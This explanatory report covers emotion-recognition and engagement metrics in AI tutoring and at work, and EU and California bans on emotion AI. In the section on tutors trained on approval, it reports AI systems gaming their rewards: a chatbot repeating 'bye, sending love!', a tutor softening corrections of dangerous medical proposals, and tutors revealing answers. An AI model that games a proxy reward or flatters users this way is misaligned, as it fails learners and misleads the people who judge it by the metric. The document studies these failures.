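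In another experiment, the tutor told some learners that their correct answers were wrong. These learners reported more confusion and spent longer studying the explanation that followed. They also learned more than people who received accurate feedback, but again only if they said the feedback had confused them. The researchers randomly varied the contradictions and the feedback, but they could not randomly assign confusion. The learners who noticed something was wrong may have learned more because they were paying more attention.

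Confusion also has to be resolved to help learning. D'Mello and Graesser describe a study in which people tried to work out why devices such as doorbells had broken, then watched a recording of themselves and rated their confusion second by second. Those whose confusion peaked and then declined did better on a later test than those whose confusion kept rising. So a tutor that maximized confusion would be no better than one that minimized it. D'Mello and Graesser don't recommend deliberately confusing students who are already struggling or might drop out, and they note that most of the evidence comes from laboratories.

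The feeling of having learned can be a poor target too. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly divided physics students at Harvard into two groups for two classes. In the first class, one group listened to a polished lecture while the other tried to solve the same problems in small teams before seeing the solutions. The groups swapped methods for the second class. Everyone received the same handouts, and at the end of each class the students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a 12-question test.

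The 149 students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after active classes than after lectures, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. A program that picked the teaching method with the better ratings would have picked the lecture, even if it had read the students' opinions without error. Deslauriers and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to students taking the mental effort of active classes as a sign that they were learning badly.

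The Harvard result doesn't hold for everyone. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* found a similar pattern, though only as an association. In courses with a lot of group activity, 67.5 percent of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 percent in courses with little. But *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomized crossover trial, found that medical students felt they learned more in active sessions. These students already had a degree and a year of medical school, so they may have been better judges of their own learning. A tutor that relied on how much students felt they had learned could therefore suit experienced students but mislead beginners, who are less able to notice the mistake.

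### Chatbots and tutors trained on approval

Developers have seen Goodhart's law in conversational systems, mostly with written feedback or judgments of text. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly to earn "Love" reactions from users. Messages that had received these reactions often ended with phrases like "bye, sending love!", and the chatbot began to overuse such phrases. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2.0 percent when the reactions had moderate weight in training, and to 2.8 percent when they had heavy weight. Only the heavily weighted version said goodbye repeatedly in the same conversation.

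*ClinTutor-R1* (2025) describes early experiments with different rewards for an AI tutor that teaches groups of medical students. When the reward emphasized friendliness or the sentiment of the dialogue, the tutor sometimes softened or avoided a correction after a student had proposed something medically dangerous. When the reward emphasized whether the group reached the right diagnosis, the tutor learned to reveal it too early. The paper reports no rates for either behavior, so it isn't clear how common they were.

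*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) summarizes related research on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to please its user. It reports that optimizing for immediate satisfaction damages trust in the long run and can encourage dependence.

There is less direct evidence about learning platforms. Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *MC-CPO*, analyzed more than 21 million student interactions on two platforms in Taiwan and China. On one platform, 26.5 percent of interactions were "engagement events" with no corresponding gain in the student's estimated mastery, and on the other 3.1 percent were. They regard this as proof that, in practice, students can be engaged without learning. But a student who practices something she already knows may also show no gain, and that practice can help her remember it. The large difference between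 the platforms may be due more to how each estimates mastery than to how well it teaches. The figures also don't show that optimizing for engagement caused the gap between engagement and mastery.

*The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) uses a stricter measure of engagement, based on whether students change their code after reading a tutor's feedback. This measure matched students' opinions of the feedback better than ratings of its teaching quality did. But the paper warns that optimizing for engagement alone can encourage superficial success. For example, a student can follow every suggestion and end up with a working program that she couldn't write again.

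### Two robots that learned from children's faces

Few tutors are known to have trained on facial readings, and the clearest examples are two small projects with a furry robot called Tega. In Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues' *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* (2016), preschoolers aged 3 to 5 played a Spanish vocabulary game with the robot for two months. A phone beside it ran Affectiva's software, which estimated the child's valence (from −100 to 100) and engagement (from 0 to 100). The robot learned which responses, such as acting excited or yawning, earned the highest reward:

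*reward* = 0.4 × (valence + 100)/2 + 0.6 × engagement

The formula includes no measure of the child's Spanish. A child with a neutral, motionless face (0 on both measures) earns the robot 20 points out of 100. If engagement here means how much the face moves, as on the Affectiva page described earlier, a child with a strong frown might score −50 on valence and 60 on engagement, earning the robot 46 points. The robot would then score higher by annoying a child than by letting her concentrate with a still face, and higher still by making her laugh.

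Valence rose between the first and last sessions among children whose robot learned from their faces, and fell among those whose robot kept its initial rules. The children also learned new words, but the advantage Gordon and colleagues report for the learning robot is in valence, which was part of its reward. This shows that a tutor can learn to change children's expressions, which is the first half of the worry about jokes, but not that the children learned less as a result.

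The second project made learning part of the reward. Park, Grover and colleagues, in *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization* (2019), studied 67 children aged 4 to 6, all bilingual or learning English. The robot told stories, asked questions about them and had the child retell each one. Half of its reward depended on engagement and half on the words and grammar the child used in the retelling. The engagement half compared the child's facial arousal with her own usual range, but was always higher when she answered a question than when she didn't, regardless of her facial arousal. Over three months, children with the personalized robot learned and retained more of the target words than children whose robot followed a fixed curriculum and children who had no robot.

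This is encouraging, but the personalized robot also adapted the difficulty of its stories to each child's language, so the comparison can't show whether the facial readings helped or whether the learning half of the reward had to make up for them. Adding a third robot that adapted only to the retellings would have shown which was true. The claim that a camera-based tutor trained purely on engagement would teach less therefore rests on an analogy with text-based systems and on studies of human teaching. The analogy is good, but nobody appears to have tested the claim by measuring students' later learning.

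### Enjoyment, engagement and exams without AI

Several studies from 2026 measure learning after students lose access to AI, although none of the tools was built to maximize engagement. The largest, with 7,200 students, is Li, Bray and colleagues' *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026). University instructors designed their own AI tools, such as practice tutors and simulated business clients, and the researchers randomly chose which classes got them immediately and which got them a term later. On exams without AI, students in the classes with the tools improved by 0.32 standard deviations relative to the others. Engagement, measured by attendance or activity records, changed by −0.07 and satisfaction in course evaluations by −0.11, but neither change was statistically significant.

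A university that judged these tools by engagement or course evaluations would have concluded that they did nothing. The uncertainty is considerable, though. The engagement result is compatible with anything from a fall of 0.35 standard deviations to a rise of 0.20, and engagement meant different things in different courses. In a separate survey of students who had used the tools, 16 times as many said the AI had improved their experience as said it had made it worse. Like the exam results, the survey results favored the tools, while the course evaluations, which also ask for students' opinions, showed no clear change.

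Enjoyment and learning can also rise together. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), 211 undergraduates studied a topic with or without access to AI. Those with access reported 11 percent more enjoyment and scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an immediate test. A week later, without AI, they still scored 3.9 points higher, or 0.21 standard deviations. This is evidence against the general claim that enjoyable learning must be shallow. But the students used general tools that nobody had tuned to increase enjoyment, so the result doesn't show that a program could raise learning by pursuing enjoyment.

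*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found that students with earlier access to AI help in a course on mathematical proofs earned higher homework scores but did not do significantly better on the next exam, which they took without AI. An instructor who judged the software by homework scores would have seen an improvement that the exam scores did not confirm. Later, when students could choose how much to use the tools, those who used the chatbot more had lower exam scores. Students with less confidence in their ability also used it more, so the chatbot may not have caused the lower scores.

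### Performing for the camera

People also respond to a score, and they can change their expressions more deliberately than a tutor can. Scientific American reports that AI interviews have become so common in South Korea that job coaches often make their clients practice them. Jonathan Gratch, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the magazine that expressions are "kind of tools we use to influence each other". An applicant who smiles at the camera on her coach's advice is using her expression this way, and the software may record the smile correctly.

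If everyone smiled 10 points more, the ranking would stay the same and only the average would rise. A company comparing this year's average with last year's would wrongly conclude that morale had improved. The ranking suffers when some people perform more than others. If performing adds variation that has nothing to do with the real state, the correlation falls from *r* to

*r* / √(1 + *k*)

where *k* is the added variation divided by the variation already in the score. With *r* = .30 and *k* = 1, the correlation drops to .21.

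Masking can reverse how employees rank on a stress measure, not just add noise to it. Suppose a relaxed employee would score 3 for tension and a strained one would score 7. If the strained employee fears for her job and hides enough tension to lower her score by 5 points, she scores 2 and appears calmer than her relaxed colleague. People with the most to hide have the strongest reason to mask, so a stress reading could miss the employees it is meant to find.

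Service workers already have to manage their feelings or expressions to satisfy an employer, which sociologists call emotional labor. An agent who scores well on a call-center tone tool may have given customers the warmth the company wants, but her score would be a poor guide to her own well-being because she is paid to sound warm. Some employees object to emotion AI on privacy grounds, as did the workers Roemmich and colleagues interviewed. For them, keeping a straight face is one of the few ways to hide their feelings from a camera, but it takes effort that could go into the work.

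Students also pretend to be engaged, with or without software. The full title of *Development of a self-report instrument for measuring in-class student engagement* calls pretending to engage "a significant unrecognized problem". The participants were pharmacy students in classes built around group tasks, where an instructor can easily mistake a group that looks busy for one that is working. A camera gives students another reason to look engaged. The Hangzhou students who reportedly stopped yawning in lessons and slept through the breaks could have raised their attention scores without being any less tired.

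Performing for the device can be useful. The pupils in Jinhua who read louder because of their headbands may have got some extra practice. Driver cameras are the best case, because a driver monitored for closed eyes mostly has to keep her eyes open to score well, which is what the company wants. She could cover the lens, but the company can easily detect that. An office worker monitored for smiles can score well without being any happier, and nobody would notice.

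A manager whose bonus depends on the team's score can reduce the workload, which is expensive, or tell people to look cheerful in meetings, which costs nothing. He can also move the least cheerful person to another team. Scientific American reports that Zenus, a company that scans crowds at events, told Hilton that an event with puppies and ice cream had been more engaging than an open bar. That finding is useful for pleasing guests for an hour, but the same measure applied to staff meetings would reward a manager for entertaining the staff.

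### Rewarding learning instead

The obvious remedy is to reward a tutor for how much its student learns. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, tried this with a language-model tutor and a simulated student, another language model that makes real mistakes in mathematics. An earlier system had tested the student on the problem it had just discussed, with the tutor's words still available, so the tutor could earn the reward most easily by telling the student the answer.

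Macina and colleagues made the test harder to exploit. After the conversation, the student had to solve a new version of the problem, and could see only what it had written itself. They measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

*gain* = (success rate after − success rate before) / (1 − success rate before)

A student who goes from 40 to 55 percent has a gain of .15/.60, or .25. A tutor trained on this reward alone still gave away the solution in 61 percent of conversations. Doing so no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either, so nothing in the training discouraged the habit. After the researchers added penalties for giving away solutions and for factual mistakes, the share fell to 31 percent. The measured gain was almost the same in both cases (.23 and .25), so the learning score did not reveal that one tutor gave away solutions about twice as often as the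 other.

Training also changed behavior that wasn't part of the reward. In a version based on a larger model, requests that the student justify an answer rose from 9 to 22 percent of the tutor's moves, which most teachers would welcome. But the tutor completely stopped asking students to work on their own. Independent work helps over many problems, and the reward covered only one. Even a good learning test is a proxy, and software trained on it will neglect whatever it leaves out. The experiment also involved no human students, who can get bored, forget things overnight or quit.

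Olukola and Rahimi propose limiting what a tutor may do instead of perfecting its reward. Their program still optimizes for engagement, but it can teach a topic only after the student has mastered the prerequisites, and it has limits on easy actions such as constant encouragement. They report that average mastery gain increased by 18 percent with data from one platform and 54 percent with data from the other. Mastery was estimated, so a trial with a later exam would be a better test.

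Exams can serve that purpose at scale, as the trial across 19 universities shows. A school could let a tutoring company use any readings it liked, then judge the product by how well students do weeks later without its help. Employers can use similar measures, such as the number of crashes in a vehicle fleet, but most office jobs have no outcome as clear as an exam. An employer who switches from a morale score to sales figures also replaces one incentive with another, since staff can raise sales by pressuring customers.

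### Asking the person, and testing again

A more modest remedy is to use a reading only as a reason to ask the student a question. If the software flags a student as possibly lost, the tutor asks her a question and uses her answer to decide what to do next. A wrong reading then leads to one unnecessary question. The tutor also has no incentive to produce a particular expression in the student, as long as nobody rewards it for keeping the number of prompts down.

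A tutor should ask a student to explain the last step rather than ask whether she is confused, because learners in the contradiction experiments were reluctant to admit confusion but revealed it when they answered questions about the material. Trials comparing detector-timed questions with randomly timed ones found no clear overall advantage for either, so the benefit may come mostly from the asking. In the university trial, 16 percent of instructors used a simpler method that doesn't require interpreting anyone's face. They looked through students' conversations with the AI to see where people were getting stuck.

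Developers can also give the score less weight. The chatbot trained on "Love" reactions became repetitive only in the version that weighted those reactions heavily, and its developers found that they could limit the problem effectively by trying different weights. This worked because they were also reading the responses. A school that sees only a dashboard would not notice if its tutor started repeating a phrase like "bye, sending love!".

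Finally, a vendor can repeat its accuracy tests after the product is in use. People tested beforehand have no reason to fake attention or emotion, and *On Goodhart's law* argues that such tests can miss failures that appear only after deployment. Each year, the vendor could ask a random sample of students or workers, at random moments, how attentive they are or what they feel, and check whether the scores still match their answers. It would have to keep the answers from teachers and managers, or people would fake those too.

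There is little direct evidence on how well such checks work, and small ones would often miss a fall in the correlation. A vendor would need about 170 people in each of the two tests to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from .30 to zero, and about 1,400 in each to have the same chance of detecting a fall from .30 to .20. A single school would struggle to test that many people, but a vendor with hundreds of schools as customers could do it every year.

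## What lawmakers and regulators have concluded from the evidence

Since February 2, 2025, the European Union has banned most software that infers emotions from people's faces, voices or bodies at work and in education. California adopted a ban for employers in September 2026. Lawmakers in both places doubted that the software works. They also objected to the power it gives employers and schools, which would remain a problem even if the software became more accurate.

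### The European ban

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans marketing or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons (quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*). The ban applies both to vendors and to the schools and employers that use their products.

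The legislators gave their reasons in recital 44, one of the introductory notes that guide how courts read the law. They had "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition and listed three shortcomings: limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalizability. Barrett and colleagues had used the same three criteria in their 2019 review of facial expressions. Apart from accuracy, the legislators were concerned that intrusive readings could lead to unfair treatment of workers and students, who have less power than their employers and schools.

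The limit to biometric data comes from the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system, which covers only software that works from biometric data, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). Under the Act, biometric data means data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics, whether or not it could identify anyone. The GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, defines the term more narrowly, and the difference has caused some confusion.

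Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as highly fragmented and decentralized, which could lead authorities in different countries to treat the same product differently.

### Which readings the ban covers

Two days after the ban took effect, the Commission published its interpretation in the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines don't bind courts, but they are the best available indication of what the ban covers. The table applies them and the Act's recitals to some borderline cases.

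| What the software does | Inside the ban? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects in a webcam frame that an employee is smiling | No | A smile is a visible expression |
| Concludes from the smile that she is happy | Yes | It infers an emotion from her face |
| Infers frustration from how she types | Yes | Typing behavior is biometric data |
| Infers frustration from the words of a chat transcript | No | The words are not biometric data |
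| Detects that a driver is tired | No | Fatigue is a physical state, like pain |
| Tracks where a student looks during an online exam | No | It infers no emotion |
| Detects anger in a customer's voice | No | The ban protects staff, not customers |
| Watches for burnout through employees' heart rates | Yes | The medical and safety exceptions don't stretch to this |

The Commission reads both exceptions narrowly. "Safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft, and general monitoring of stress at work doesn't qualify. So an employer can't justify a chair that detects nervousness by arguing that it gives early warning of overload, but could still run sentiment analysis on the same employee's messages. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the ban also covers recruitment and probation periods. It would therefore apply to the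 kind of facial analysis that HireVue gave up.

The ban is harder to apply to attention. Tracking where students look is legal, but the Commission says a school may not use an emotion recognition system to infer their interest and attention. Sharma and colleagues' webcam prototype reports only "concentration", but it calculates that score by classifying each face as happy, sad or angry, so it would probably fall under the ban. A tool that computed a similar score from head position alone might be legal, even if it measured attention no better.

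Vendors therefore have a reason to describe their products carefully. According to EPIC, Retorio says its coaching software for customer service staff falls outside the Act because it is only "checking facial expressions". EPIC argues that the software counts as emotion recognition because it also suggests how other people might interpret those expressions emotionally.

Changing a label from "bored" to "head down" can be legitimate, because "head down" more accurately describes what a camera detects. But a teacher can still infer boredom from "head down", and the ban covers only inferences made by software.

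EPIC also wanted regulators to state that the ban applies whether or not a system succeeds in inferring emotion. Otherwise, a vendor could argue that the ban doesn't cover its product because the product can't detect what anyone feels.

### The Dutch consultation and a British warning

In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked for public comments on the ban, and EPIC made these arguments in its reply. A coalition of nine Dutch groups led by Amnesty International (2025) also replied, and said it had campaigned for a total ban on emotion recognition while the EU was drafting the Act.

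Werner (2025), in *Dutch Regulators Call for Clarity on AI Emotion Recognition Ban*, summarizes the authority's report on the responses. Some respondents saw possible benefits in monitoring stress or personalizing lessons, while many worried about privacy. Respondents also found "emotions", "intentions" and "physical states" poorly defined, and asked whether software that detects fatigue or stress from the face would be illegal. The Act's recitals settle the question for fatigue, but stress is less clear because it is partly a bodily state and partly a feeling.

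In July 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (*AP*, 2025) published its own assessment of emotion recognition in customer service, wearables and language models. It called the practice "dubious and risky" and said it isn't always clear how these systems recognize emotions or whether the results are reliable. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said a high heart rate is not always a sign of fear, which fits the laboratory finding that no bodily pattern reliably identifies an emotion. He said anyone who wants to recognize emotions must use reliable technology, which often doesn't happen now. He treated whether society should allow the practice at all as a separate, ethical question.

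Britain's Information Commissioner's Office issued a similar warning in October 2022. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, called the market for emotion AI immature and said the technology might never work. The office had not yet seen a system that complied with data protection law. It issued the warning under existing law and did not introduce a ban.

EPIC's submission overstates the findings of the 2019 review, which it describes as a meta-analysis of more than 1,000 studies and sums up as "it doesn't work". The pooled figures on how often people make the expected facial expression came from 76 studies, and they show that feelings and faces are linked, but only weakly.

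### California's AB 1883

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on September 30, 2026, along with three other laws on technology at work, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognize, infer or predict their emotional state, or to collect neural data, meaning measurements of activity in the brain or the rest of the nervous system.

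Under the law, a "workplace surveillance tool" can be almost any program or device that collects information about employees, including their communications. Because the law is not limited to biometric data, it appears to cover the chat analysis that the EU permits. The law might not cover a product that reports only a team's average mood, since it refers to an individual's emotional state, but the software would normally have to score individual messages first.

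The ban on neural data applies whatever the employer wants to learn. An office that gave its staff headbands like those in Jinhua would break the law even if the software scored only attention. An attention score from a webcam would probably be legal as long as it involved no emotional state, but the law doesn't define that term.

AB 1883 covers private employers, labor contractors and public bodies, including cities, school districts and the University of California. It protects only employees, so it bars a school district from reading its teachers' emotions but not its pupils'. Job applicants also appear to be unprotected by the law, as do independent contractors, whom an earlier draft included.

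The safety clause is hard to interpret. The law permits a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. Employers may infer emotions or collect neural data for safety reasons if the final condition applies only to "otherwise", but not if it also applies to "safety". The April draft clearly took the stricter position, but legislators later dropped that wording, which supports the looser reading. The answer matters for products such as SmartCap, a headband that uses EEG to warn mine workers of fatigue.

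A separate exemption covers the development of aircraft and of products or services for national security, military, space or defense purposes. It applies only when the employer needs the tool to comply with a federal statute, regulation or binding contract, and only to the operations those rules cover. A defense contractor couldn't use the exemption to monitor moods in an unrelated sales office.

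Each violation carries a penalty of up to $500. If a court counted one violation per employee, a call center that analyzed the emotions of 100 agents would owe at most $50,000 in penalties, far less than the European maximum. The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can also seek punitive damages and a court order to stop the practice. Senate amendments removed employees' own right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

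AB 1883 has no starting date of its own, so it takes effect on January 1, 2027, under the general rule described in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

### What a ban might block

Business groups argued that a blanket ban would also stop legitimate uses. In *Workplace surveillance tools* (2026), the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes their examples, including software that detects shouting or calls for help, cameras that detect unsafe driving, and tools that flag inappropriate behavior toward customers. The groups preferred rules on how employers use such tools, particularly before taking action against a worker.

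Most of these examples don't require software to infer an emotion. A microphone can detect a shout by its loudness, a camera can detect closed eyes or a phone in the driver's hand, and a supervisor can reread an abusive message. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) says the bill severely restrains tools for monitoring productivity and worksite access. The final text allows both kinds of monitoring unless the tool uses AI to infer emotions or collects neural data.

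The loss could be greater in education, where iTalk2Learn's responses to emotion seemed to reduce boredom. A European school could probably use a version that relied on the children's words, but not one that inferred frustration from the sound of their voices. So far the loss looks modest, because trials of tutors that respond to emotion or attention have not clearly shown that these readings improve learning overall. But a blanket ban would also exclude a future system whose readings did improve learning.

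EPIC wants no exceptions, even for safety, arguing that limits on driving time, mandatory breaks and sensors that detect swerving can deal with drowsy drivers. Those measures may well help, but EPIC gives no evidence that they would work as well as eyelid cameras. Despite their weaknesses, the Australian fleet's records are better evidence for those cameras than any we have for morale scores.

EPIC is right that if lawmakers ban emotion recognition because it is unreliable, it makes little sense to allow it where a mistake could injure someone. This objection doesn't apply to fatigue cameras, which look for closed eyes, but it would apply to software that claims to detect from a pilot's face that he is angry or suicidal.

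### Requiring proof instead

A middle course would be to require vendors to show that a system measures what they claim before they can sell it. This would keep invalid morale scores off the market without banning eyelid cameras that work. Vendors would also have to publish error rates, which buyers now seldom see.

The rule would have to specify the test, because FaceReader's 88 percent on posed pictures would satisfy a regulator who asked only for "accuracy". A useful rule would require companies to test the product on new people in the setting where it will operate, and to report results separately for different groups. For claims about feelings or attention, it would also require comparing the product's output with people's own reports.

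SB 947, signed with AB 1883, regulates employers' decisions rather than the readings of workers' emotions. It bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other information. This could protect an agent whose accent lowers her tone score, provided that her supervisor listens to her calls. It would do little for an employee who loses a promotion because a manager partly believes a "stressed" label.

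### If the software became accurate

Better accuracy would weaken the argument for a ban based on errors but strengthen the one based on privacy. Suppose 10 of 100 employees are distressed about something private. A poor system flags 3 of them and wrongly flags 18 of the other 90. A much better one flags 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 2 of the others. The drop in false flags from 18 to 2 removes most of the case against the software as a faulty instrument, but the employer now discovers the private distress of 9 people instead of 3.

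EPIC says that harms to privacy and autonomy exist "regardless of the efficacy of the product". It adds that students can hardly give free consent when refusing might mean changing schools. Oakland Privacy, which supported AB 1883, told the California committee that how people feel on a given day is "literally what privacy is made of".

These arguments also need evidence. EPIC cites a survey in which 58 percent of students said monitoring made them hold back their honest thoughts, but the survey covered school surveillance in general, so it doesn't show what emotion recognition would add. The privacy argument is also weaker when monitoring directly benefits the person being monitored. A truck driver may accept a camera that wakes him if he falls asleep but object to one that reports to his manager that he seems unhappy.

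The EU ban covers only biometric data, so it applies to analysis of people's voices but not their words. This limit fits the argument about reliability better than the one about privacy. In the monologue study by El-Tawil and colleagues, the best agreement with speakers' own ratings came from transcripts, not voices. The limit is reasonable if the aim is to keep out bad measurements, but an employer may learn more about what staff feel from their messages than from their faces.

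California's law covers both. The committee called emotion inference "scientifically questionable" but left open whether the tools work as advertised. The only finding in the final act explains why the law applies to cities with their own charters. A vendor that proved its software accurate would have a strong reply to the first half of the EU's recital 44, but not the same argument against California's ban, which doesn't rest on any official finding that the software fails.
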